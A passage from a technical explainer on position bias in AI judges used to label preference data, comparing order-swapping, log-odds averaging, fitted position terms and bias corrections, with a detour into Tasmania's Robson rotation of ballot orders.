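Averaging the log-odds avoids the shrinkage, because the average of Δ + κ and Δ − κ is exactly Δ if κ is constant. The odds for A are 4.48 to 1 when it is shown first and 0.61 to 1 when it is shown second. Their geometric mean is 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62.2%. Cai and colleagues prove this result and use it to distinguish a judge's underlying preference from its average behaviour across the two orders. Averaging log-odds needs no more judge calls than averaging probabilities.

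Averaging log-odds does need meaningful probabilities, however. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 99.99% in one order and 20% in the other. The average probability is 60%, but the average log-odds correspond to 98%, because the 99.99% dominates. The problem is worse with plain win-or-loss labels, because their log-odds are infinite.

Judges that explain their reasoning before choosing often give extreme probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how widely judges spread their probability over the possible verdicts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts on RewardBench was 0.065 when it answered directly and 0.002 when it reasoned first. The written reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the judge names a winner, so the final probability indicates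 little about how close the decision was.

### Ties and dropped pairs

With win-or-loss verdicts, a developer has to decide what to do when the two orders give different verdicts. In the example, A wins in both orders 31% of the time, B wins in both 11% of the time, and the verdicts differ 58% of the time.

If a contradiction counts as a tie, with half a win for each response, A's average is 59.8%. This must equal the average of the probabilities, because both measure the same expected wins.

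The result is worse at a temperature of zero. Every pair with a quality gap smaller than κ, including the example, becomes a tie, and the label doesn't show which response is better.

Such pairs can still contain useful information if the developer has the judge's probabilities. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of combining the orders, using Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and counting ties as half right. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they picked a verdict in each order and then combined the verdicts, and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities before picking a winner. On MT-Bench, another set of comparisons with human labels, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 78.1%. The gain comes from pairs on which the two orders disagree, since the other pairs get the same result either way. The judge was often more confident in the order where it was right.

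Forcing a winner makes the label overconfident on such pairs, though. It raised the mean squared error on RewardBench from 0.240 to 0.265. Keeping the averaged probability as a soft label gave almost the same accuracy with an error of 0.222, so the soft label is the better choice for training a reward model.

Another option is to drop contradictory pairs, as the developers of Rubric-ARM did. The odds that A is the winner of a remaining pair are

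P(A wins both) / P(B wins both) = [σ(Δ + κ) · σ(Δ − κ)] / [σ(−Δ − κ) · σ(−Δ + κ)] = e^(2Δ)

The position shift cancels, but the log-odds are now 2Δ instead of Δ because A had to win twice, which is why the example gives 73.1%. In the estimate of κ from contradictory verdicts, the quality gap cancelled instead, and the ratio was e^(2κ). A developer who trains on the remaining pairs would need to double β to get the same policy as before.

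Dropping also changes which pairs the reward model learns from. With a κ of 1, the judge picks the same response in both orders for 39% of equally good pairs, 42% of pairs like the example, 71% of pairs with a gap of 2 and 95% of pairs with a gap of 4. The remaining data contain fewer of the close comparisons that could teach the reward model small differences in quality. Some of this loss comes from random inconsistency rather than from the order effect.

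At a temperature of zero, dropping removes every pair with a quality gap smaller than κ. This may still be better than labelling them ties, because a tie label pulls the two scores together, while with no label the reward model's estimate of the gap depends on other pairs.

Cai and colleagues warn that a judge allowed to call ties may do so more often in one order than in the other, in which case the ties contain part of the order effect. They excluded ties from their analysis, which removed 6.6% of AI verdicts on Chatbot Arena and 11.1% on PandaLM. Their conclusions were similar when they counted ties as half wins.

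### More votes and more judges

Asking the judge again in the same order reduces random inconsistency but not the position shift. If five votes decide each label in the example, A wins 95% of the time from first place and 28% from second. The difference between positions grows from 44 percentage points to 68.

The average of 61.7% in the first table is close to the right value only by coincidence. With 25 votes it would fall to about 55%, and with many more it would approach 50%, because the response in first place would nearly always win. At a temperature of zero, the extra calls only repeat the first verdict.

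If the votes are instead split evenly between the two orders, with five in each, A wins the majority 64% of the time, B wins it 14% of the time, and they tie 22% of the time. Adding votes now makes the better response more likely to win, because its average win rate across the two orders is above 50%. But a majority label still doesn't record how close the vote was, so it overstates small quality gaps as the number of votes grows.

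A panel of different judges can cancel the shift, but only if its members lean in opposite directions. Suppose two judges agree on the quality gap of 0.5 and have shifts of +1 and −1. When A comes first, their log-odds are 1.5 and −0.5, which average to the correct 0.5 without swapping. If both have a shift of +1, the average is 1.5.

The shifts that Xu and colleagues measured suggest that it is hard to find a panel of judges whose shifts cancel out. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are capable judges from two companies, but their shifts would average +1.32 and not cancel at all. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o-mini would nearly cancel, at +0.06, but all fifteen judges together would still average +0.24. The same judge can also behave differently on another task, so a panel that balances on factual questions may not balance on summaries.

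Majority voting makes it harder for judges' shifts to cancel. Shifts of +1, +1 and −2 average to zero, but at a temperature of zero, two of the three judges vote for whichever of two equally good responses comes first. It is safer to randomise the order separately for each judge, or to have every judge see both orders. The panel can then reduce the judges' other individual errors without relying on their shifts to cancel.

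### Fitting a position term

A developer can estimate κ instead of cancelling it. With soft labels, the developer then subtracts the estimate from the log-odds of the response shown first. In the example, 1.5 − 1 gives the correct 0.5 from a single call.

For win-or-loss labels, the position term goes into the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + κs)

Here s is +1 if the winner came first and −1 if it came second. When two responses have equal scores, the ordinary loss pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.50, whichever response won. With κ = 1, the strength is 0.27 if the winner came first and 0.73 if it came second, because a win from the unfavoured position is stronger evidence of quality. After training, the developer discards κ and keeps the scores.

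The method requires a recorded order that varies separately from content. The simplest way to get this is to swap a sample of pairs. If the judge compares 1,000 pairs like the example in both orders, it will pick whichever answer comes first both times in about 509 pairs, and whichever comes second both times in about 69. That gives an estimated κ of 1.00 with a standard error of about 0.06. The developer can then label the rest of the data with one call per pair. If the order of the remaining pairs is random, an error of 0.06 in κ hardly matters. If formatted answers come first in 75% of mixed pairs, the same error leaves an offset of only about 0.03.

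In Cai and colleagues' test with only 5% of the swapped comparisons, a position term kept the rankings stable, while a method that ignored order did badly. The researchers then added eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time, whatever it contained. Each has a κ of about 2.2 and no information about quality. Adding these judges made the method that ignored order even worse. It also harmed a version of DIAL, the researchers' own method, that distinguished between judges but left out the position term. The full version of DIAL remained stable on all three benchmarks. It can explain an artificial judge's verdicts by position alone, so they need not affect the ranking, whereas simple vote counting treats them as evidence that the responses shown first are better.

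These tests ranked between five and twenty models, each with many comparisons, and used a small number of human labels. A reward model has to score individual responses that mostly appear in one comparison each, so its scores may not be as stable. More data also makes the estimate of κ more precise. In a simulation with four judges whose preferences varied between pairs in ways the model didn't predict, the typical error in κ fell from 0.37 with 400 verdicts to 0.11 with 12,800.

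Like averaging log-odds, a single fitted κ leaves half the difference in the labels when some responses gain more from first place than others.

### What a fixed number of judge calls can buy

Both-order labelling uses two calls per pair, so a developer with a fixed budget can label only half as many pairs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often swapping the order changes the judge's label. The following results are derived, not measured.

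Suppose a developer wants to know how often formatted answers beat plain ones and can afford N calls. Score each verdict 1 if the formatted answer wins and 0 if it loses. If wins are evenly split, one verdict has a variance of ¼. With N fresh pairs, each judged once in a random order, the variance of the average is

1 / (4N)

With both orders, the score for each pair is the average of its two verdicts. It is 1 or 0 if they agree, and exactly ½ if they contradict each other. Contradictory pairs therefore add no variance. If they make up a share c of the pairs, the variance per pair is (1 − c)/4. The budget covers N/2 pairs, so the variance of the average is

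(1 − c) / (2N)

This is smaller than 1/(4N) only if c is more than ½. So when fresh pairs are free, both-order labelling gives a more precise win rate only if the judge contradicts itself on more than half of the pairs. More generally, if formatted answers win a share p of verdicts, c must be more than 2p(1 − p), which is 48% when p is 60%.

A second verdict on the same pair usually repeats some of the information in the first. It corrects the first often enough to be worth more than a verdict on a new pair only when contradictions between the two are very common.

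Suppose there are 10,000 calls, κ is 1 for every pair, and the formatted answer is better by 0.5 in half of the pairs and worse by 0.5 in the other half. The judge then contradicts itself on 58% of pairs, so both-order labelling does slightly better than random order.

| Use of 10,000 calls | Pairs | Standard error of the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One call per pair, order decided by coin toss | 10,000 | 0.50 points |
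| Both orders | 5,000 | 0.46 points |
| One call per pair, formatted answer first in exactly half | 10,000 | 0.45 points |
| Majority of five votes in one random order | 2,000 | 1.12 points |

The third design does best because it removes chance imbalance without judging any pair twice. With a constant κ, it is at least as precise as both-order labelling for the same number of calls. But the developer has to know in advance which trait to balance, and can't easily balance length, tone and formatting all at once, whereas both-order labelling balances every trait automatically.

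When the judge is more consistent, both-order labelling needs more extra calls to match the precision of random order. If only 20% of pairs produce contradictions, it needs 1.6 times as many calls as random order.

The choice changes when pairs are scarce. If a developer has only 5,000 pairs but can judge each one twice, the second call multiplies the variance by 1 − c, so it helps whenever any contradictions occur. In the example, it reduces the standard error from 0.71 to 0.46 points.

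Most cases lie between free pairs and a fixed supply. Let g be the cost of producing a pair, measured in judge calls. A pair then costs 1 + g with one verdict and 2 + g with two, and both-order labelling is better if

c > 1 / (2 + g)

The threshold is 33% if a pair costs as much as one call and 10% if it costs as much as eight. In tests by Whitehouse and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave contradictory verdicts on 44% of pairs before training, so swapping would be worthwhile once a pair cost more than about a quarter of a call. After training with a consistency reward, the rate was 29%, which would raise the break-even cost to about one and a half calls.

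These thresholds apply to the win rate of one trait. A developer may prefer new pairs for other reasons, such as covering more prompts, or may swap some pairs anyway because κ is hard to estimate without swaps.

### Biases that remain after swapping

In Xu and colleagues' tests, swapping the order and taking a majority vote did not improve the final ranking over simple win counting. With either method, an average of 61% of the correct answers reached the top five across five biased judges. Removing the part of each score that length could predict raised the figure to 85%, as did jointly estimating quality, position and the judge's preference for elaboration.

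The simple win counts included every pair in both orders, so position was already balanced. The errors came mainly from the judges' preference for elaborate answers, which is the same in either order, so they don't show that swapping fails to remove order effects.

Correcting for such a preference can also reduce accuracy. On a simulated judge with no bias, the joint model found 79% of the best answers, compared with 86% for simple counting. The joint model also lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's result from 93% to 87%. The corrections worked well for the biased judges because Xu and colleagues had made elaboration unrelated to quality in this test.

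Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, build a trait correction into direct preference optimisation. The developer names a trait, and the method gives each annotator a parameter θ for how much that annotator favours it. The loss is

−log σ(u + θd)

where u is the winner's lead in the reward implied by the policy. The value of d is +1 if only the winner has the trait, −1 if only the loser has it, and 0 otherwise. This has the same form as the loss with a position term.

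To test the method, the researchers added signatures with gender-coded and race-coded first names to responses, then simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured certain names. Ordinary direct preference optimisation raised the probability of the favoured names from about 50% to 96–99%, and the corrected method removed 81–95% of that rise. With 227 real annotators, ordinary training lengthened answers by 96 tokens in a small model and 68 in a larger one. The correction removed about half of the increase.

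A trait term is less certain than a position term, even though their formulas match. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the differences between annotators' biases can be estimated from the votes, but the level of bias they share cannot. Xu and colleagues found the same limit for an AI judge's preference for length. By default, Ferrara and colleagues' method keeps the trait about as common as in the reference model, but a developer can choose another target.

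The trait correction could reduce an offset that an unbalanced order has already created, but it would also remove any deserved reward for the trait. It works only for traits that the developer specifies. When the researchers specified only one of the two name-related traits, the other stayed in the policy. They did not test the method on display order.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with a penalty on length. The average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The researchers suggest that penalising length discourages the model from expressing doubt, which takes extra words.

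Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar shift with an older length correction. At its published strength, the correction shortened answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with markdown formatting to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary training.

Swapping responses doesn't penalise any trait, so it shouldn't redirect training in the same way. It can still change the size of the rewards, which affects every bias left in them. Suppose the judge has a κ of 1 and an undeserved preference of 0.10 for elaborate answers. The table shows how three schemes would change the share of elaborate answers in the model, starting from 50%, if β stayed at 0.1.

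| Scheme | Preference in the labels | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 0.08 | 69% |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.10 | 73% |
| Contradictory pairs dropped | 0.20 | 88% |

The last two schemes remove more of the position shift, but the policy ends up with more undeserved elaboration. Real quality differences also grow, so this is a reason to adjust β after changing the scheme rather than keep the shrinkage.

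A test of the reward model's accuracy could miss this, because doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere. None of the 30 published correction methods they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. They recommend using the corrected reward for best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting models. Developers should then measure length, stated confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy, and report how the size of the rewards has changed.

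### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Constant shift | Unbalanced order | Unequal gains from first place | Other biases | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | Shrinks quality gaps | Balances it on average | Leaves about half the difference | Leaves them | 1 call per pair |
| Average of the probabilities | Shrinks quality gaps | Removes it | Leaves about half the difference | Leaves them | 2 calls |
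| Average of the log-odds | Removes it | Removes it | Leaves half the difference | Leaves them | 2 calls and usable probabilities |
| Contradictions count as ties | Shrinks quality gaps; hides close ones at temperature zero | Removes it | Leaves about half the difference | Leaves them | 2 calls |
| Contradictions dropped | Removes it, but doubles the log-odds of varying verdicts | Removes it | Leaves the full difference, on the doubled scale | Doubles them along with quality | 2 calls and many close pairs |
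| Majority vote in one order | Strengthens it | Leaves it | Leaves them | Leaves them | 1 call per vote |
| Panel in one order | Removes it only if the members' shifts cancel | Same condition | Leaves the members' average | Leaves those the members share | 1 call per judge |
| Fitted position term | Removes it | Removes it if order also varies separately from the trait | Leaves half the difference | Leaves them | 1 call, recorded order and some swapped pairs |
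| Trait term, as in BA-DPO | Doesn't address it | Can reduce the resulting offset | Can reduce the resulting offset | Reduces named traits, deserved or not | No extra calls, but a decision about the right level |

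## Rotating lists of candidates, responses and rubric options

Swapping two responses gives each of them a turn in both positions. Reversing a list of three leaves the middle response in the middle. When a list of four is reversed, the same two responses stay at the ends, so a judge that favours both ends would favour those two in both orders. Longer lists therefore need more than two orders to give every response a turn in each position, and election offices have tried several ways of choosing those orders.

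### Cyclic rotation and balanced neighbours

In cyclic rotation, the top option moves to the bottom and the others move up one place. The table shows the four rotations of A, B, C and D next to another set of four lists.

| List | Cyclic rotation | Balanced neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
| 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

Both sets are Latin squares, meaning that each option appears once in every list and once in every position. If each position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever option is there, every option gets the same total from position over the four lists.

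The two sets differ in which options are neighbours. In cyclic rotation, B comes directly after A in three lists and comes first in the fourth. If A is a poor response that makes the next one look better by contrast, B benefits three times and C and D never do. In the other set, every option comes directly after each of the others once.

Cyclic rotation also puts A above B in three of the four lists. Suppose the responses are equally good and a judge at temperature zero ranks them in the order it reads them. Then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each in 75% of the rankings. Each response still wins half of its comparisons overall, so total wins look fair. But if A always came from a new model and B from an old one, and a developer trained only on that comparison, the labels would contain an offset of log 3, or 1.10, in favour of the new model. In the set with balanced neighbours,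 lists 3 and 4 are lists 1 and 2 reversed, so each response is above every other response in two lists and below it in two. These results are calculated from the list orders and the assumed judge behaviour rather than measured.

Latin squares with balanced neighbours exist for every even number of options. For three, five or seven options, no single square has this balance, and the usual design uses twice as many lists as options.

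Random shuffling is simpler. Four options have 24 possible orders, and over many prompts each option appears in each position about equally often, and each pair of neighbours is about equally common. Over 10,000 separately shuffled lists, a given option typically comes first in a share of lists within about 0.4 percentage points of 25%. But over four lists, an option has a 32% chance of never coming first, and the chance that each option comes first exactly once is only 9%.

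A balanced square is therefore most useful when the judge ranks the same responses several times. If it ranks each set only once, shuffling each set separately is enough. A developer can also combine the two methods by randomly assigning the letters to the responses for each prompt and then following the square. With random letters, even cyclic rotation wouldn't systematically favour the new model.

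### Voters who number straight down the list

The Australian state of Tasmania introduced rotation because of how its voters rank candidates. In elections for its lower house, the House of Assembly, each party has a column of names, and voters number the candidates in order of preference. When officials exclude a candidate with few votes, each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next preference marked on it. Some voters number a column from top to bottom, which officials call a linear vote and many Australians call a donkey vote.

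In 1979 Tasmania adopted a remedy promoted by Neil Robson, a member of the House. Under Robson rotation, printers produce as many versions of a column as it has candidates. Hawkey (2008), in *A discussion paper on Robson rotation in Tasmania*, gives the versions for five names:

- A B C D E
- B D A E C
- C A E B D
- D E B C A
- E C D A B

Each name takes every position once, and each pair of names is adjacent in two versions, but always in the same order. For example, D comes directly after B both times. If officials exclude B, all the linear votes from the version with B on top pass to D. D then has the linear votes from two of the five versions, while A, C and E each have those from one.

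This mattered in the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which also uses Robson rotation. In a 5% sample of ballot papers from its 1998 election, 22.6% were linear votes. The territory's electoral commission concluded that linear voting helped two members win their seats.

The ACT responded by increasing the versions to 60 for a column of five names and 420 for a column of seven. With 60 versions, each possible ordering of the top three names appears once (5 × 4 × 3), which spreads linear votes evenly down to the third preference. According to Elections ACT's *Ballot papers*, the territory prints 60 versions for each of its five-member electorates.

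Printing ballots in every possible order would take 120 versions for five names, 5,040 for seven and 40,320 for eight. Hawkey warns that so many versions would make printing errors more likely and take longer to check before early and postal voting. Printers would also have to spread the orders evenly within each bundle of about 100 ballots. Otherwise, some polling places could receive more ballots favouring a particular candidate.

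### Tasmania doubles its versions

Tasmanian voters were less likely to number straight down. In two divisions at the 2006 House of Assembly election, 8.3% of the ballot papers that Hawkey examined were linear votes within a party's column. Stronger candidates received up to three times as many linear votes as weaker ones, which suggests that some voters chose the top candidate deliberately and then numbered the rest in order. The share of linear votes therefore overstates the order effect on first preferences. On another 5.2% of papers, voters started at a name lower down, continued to the bottom and then went back to the top.

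Fully linear votes were rarer on single-column ballots, at 1.1% in a 2007 upper house election and 1.4% in two council elections. However, 18.6% of voters in the upper house election and 27.9% in the council elections apparently chose their first few preferences carefully and then numbered the remaining boxes in sequence.

Hawkey discussed adding a second copy of each version, with the names below the top one reversed, as a cheaper alternative to the ACT's system. For example, B D A E C would be paired with B C E A D. If officials exclude B, its linear votes are split between D and C.

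Doubling also balances every pair. In the original five versions, one member of each pair is above the other three times, but in the ten new versions each is above the other five times. If two candidates from a party are competing for the last seat, linear votes should therefore split almost evenly between them. The split isn't always exact, because some ballot papers stay with candidates who have already won. Three candidates competing for one seat may still get unequal shares.

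The Tasmanian Electoral Commission's *Robson rotation discussion paper* page summarises nine responses to the proposal. Four, including the election analyst Antony Green's, supported doubling the number of versions, while Robson saw little advantage in any change. The Parliament of Tasmania's *Electoral Amendment Bill 2009 Second Reading Speech* (2009) announced that the government would double the number. *Proportional Representation*, from ECANZ, the council of Australian and New Zealand electoral authorities, confirms that House of Assembly ballots now use two versions per candidate in a column. Local councils still use one. ECANZ also records that Tasmania moved to seven-member divisions in 2024. A party with seven candidates needs 14 versions of its column under this rule.

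Rotation starts from a random order. The Tasmanian Electoral Commission's *Approved Procedure* (2005) has officials draw this order using slips with the candidates' names in identical opaque spheres. The Tasmanian Government's *Electoral Regulations 2015* (2015) set the later printing orders for columns of up to 12 names. If four names are drawn in the order A B C D, the later orders are D C A B, B A D C and C D B A. Each name takes every position once across the four lists, but A and B are next to each other in all of them, so balancing positions doesn't guarantee that each name appears equally often beside every other name.

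### Practical costs for election offices

The Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025) recommends that each U.S. state draw one random order of the alphabet for all its contests, as California does. Staff then have a single order to check when they proofread and audit ballots. Separate draws for each contest take more work, and counties may carry them out differently.

The guide recommends mechanical devices such as bingo cages because observers can watch them. Someone drawing paper slips might recognise a name, and according to the guide, computer programs are hard to inspect and don't produce the same result twice. Developers can easily solve the last problem for AI labels by saving the random seed, which lets them repeat the shuffle exactly.

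The guide also suggests California's rotation by district, which is cyclic, so candidates mostly keep the same neighbours. According to the U.S. Alliance for Election Excellence's *Ballot Order* page, the guide draws on research, but nobody has yet tested it with voters or put it into practice, although some states already use the methods it describes.

One of these methods uses a random draw but still gives candidates unequal chances of being listed first. North Carolina draws a starting letter and lists candidates in ordinary alphabetical order from there, either forwards or backwards. The guide's example has five candidates, Cohen, Garcia, Li, Tawa and Williams. If all letters and both directions are equally likely, Li comes first 25% of the time, but Garcia and Williams each come first only 17% of the time, because the gaps between the candidates' initials differ. A fully shuffled alphabet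 would give all five candidates a 20% chance.

### The order of a rubric's options

An AI judge that scores one response at a time may still have to choose from a list. For example, a rubric might define each score from 1 to 5, and the judge would pick the definition that fits best. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* measures how the order of those definitions affects the score.

The researchers tested six open-weight judges on 2,816 scoring tasks from four datasets. MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench contained chatbot answers, HANNA contained stories by human writers, and SummEval contained news summaries. Only reversing the scores would have left 3 in the middle, so they used five cyclic rotations of 1–5 and five of 5–1. Across these ten orders, each score appeared twice in each position. A judge unaffected by order would therefore choose each position 20% of the time, however good or bad the responses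 were.

The table shows the results for SummEval. The last two columns compare the average score over the ten orders with scores from ten runs in the usual order, 1 to 5.

| Judge | Chose first option | Chose last option | Gain in correlation with human ratings | Prompts with a different top response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.083 | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.018 | 38% |
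| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.050 | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.011 | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.035 | 36% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.027 | 33% |

On all four datasets, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option and Gemma-3-27B favoured the last. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no position bias. Three- and five-point scales generally produced less bias than two- or nine-point ones. With two options, Gemma-3-27B's average bias was equivalent to choosing its favoured position about 59% of the time.

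Exactly balanced orders were hardly better than random shuffling. With ten judgements per response, the two methods' correlations with human ratings differed by at most 0.015, and the difference was statistically significant in only two of twelve comparisons. Balanced orders did significantly better than the fixed order in eight of twelve comparisons, and never significantly worse.

The results partly support the researchers' conclusion that varying the order improves a judge's agreement with people only when the judge is strongly biased. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B had the strongest position preference but gained less than Qwen3.5-9B, whose preference was much weaker.

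Some of the gain may come from finer scores rather than less bias. At temperature zero, repeating one order nearly always gives the same whole number, but averaging the scores from ten orders can give a fractional score such as 3.4. In a separate test on stories, the correlation between Qwen3.5-9B's scores and human ratings rose from 0.22 to 0.31 at higher temperatures, although the model's position bias stayed the same.

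Three balanced orders achieved 70% of the gain from ten, and five achieved 87%, while repeating the fixed order ten times achieved only 8%. Simple averaging would produce a similar pattern. If each order adds independent error and the gain is proportional to the error variance removed, three orders should achieve (1 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/10), or 74%, of the gain from ten, and five should achieve 89%.

Order affected the choice of the best response more than these small changes in correlation suggest. Across the three datasets with competing responses, switching from the fixed order to the balanced average changed the top response on 15–41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, changed its top response on 21–38%. Some of these changes may come from broken ties, since several of the four responses to a prompt can easily share the same whole-number score. The changes would still matter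 to a developer who trains on the top response or uses best-of-n selection.

When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. One study found a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests. Qwen3.5-9B's engagement scores for stories, for example, were 0.52 points above their average when engagement came first and 0.25 points below it when engagement came fourth. Rotating the options for each score wouldn't remove this effect, so the criteria need to be rotated or shuffled separately.

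Changing the instructions helped less reliably. Telling judges to ignore the order of the options reduced the estimated bias by 1%, and asking them to check the options step by step reduced it by 8%. Showing two worked examples, one from each end of the scale, reduced it by 34%. Writing the options as prose instead of a list increased it by 21%. The study didn't include the latest proprietary models. It also didn't train a model on the scores, so it didn't measure the effect on a trained policy.

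### From one ranking to many labels

Robson rotation spreads the benefit of linear votes across candidates, but it doesn't correct any individual ballot paper. This is enough for an election, because only the totals count. A developer who rotates the order of responses when ranking them for training gets the same protection across the dataset, but each ranking still contains an order effect.

Ranking four responses once produces six comparison labels. If the first response gained 0.5 in log-odds from its position, it would have that advantage in all three of its comparisons, and its chance of beating an equally good response would be 62% instead of 50%. The six labels can't contradict each other, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The bias therefore can't show up as a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is possible when each pair is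 compared separately.

Pairwise labels taken from the same ranking also contain less independent information than their number suggests. Suppose one of four equally good responses is formatted, and the judge ranks them in list order. If the list is shuffled, the formatted response is equally likely to win zero, one, two or all three of its comparisons. Its win rate over those three comparisons varies as much as it would over 1.8 separately shuffled ones. A judge that ranked equal responses at random would give the same result, so the loss comes from taking several labels from one ranking, not from the order effect. Developers should base their error estimates on the number of rankings, not the number of extracted pairs.

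Some developers use only the highest- and lowest-ranked responses, as Hahm and colleagues did with GPT-4.1's rankings. These two responses usually differ greatly in quality, so their order in the list is less likely to reverse the judge's preference. But if all the responses are nearly equal and the judge favours earlier positions, the selected pair will tend to be the first and last on the list.

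Averaging each response's rank across several list orders before extracting any pairs reduces the shared error. With the balanced square, a judge that only followed list order would give all four responses an average rank of 2.5, and the tie would show the developer that the rankings contained no evidence of quality. Extracting pairs from each ranking first would instead produce 24 labels that looked like preferences.

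The square requires four judge calls, and the judge reads 16 responses in total. Labelling all six pairs in both orders requires 12 calls and 24 responses. Rankings can therefore use less computation, although a longer list may be harder for the judge to assess. The rubric results suggest that three random orders might achieve most of the benefit, but they concern lists of scores, and lists of responses could need a different number.

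Repeated rankings can also show whether order affects some ranks more than others. Many Tasmanian voters chose their first few preferences carefully and then numbered straight down the list. If an AI judge does something similar, its top choice will stay the same when the order changes, but its lower ranks will shift. In that case, a developer could keep the comparisons involving the top response and discard the rest.
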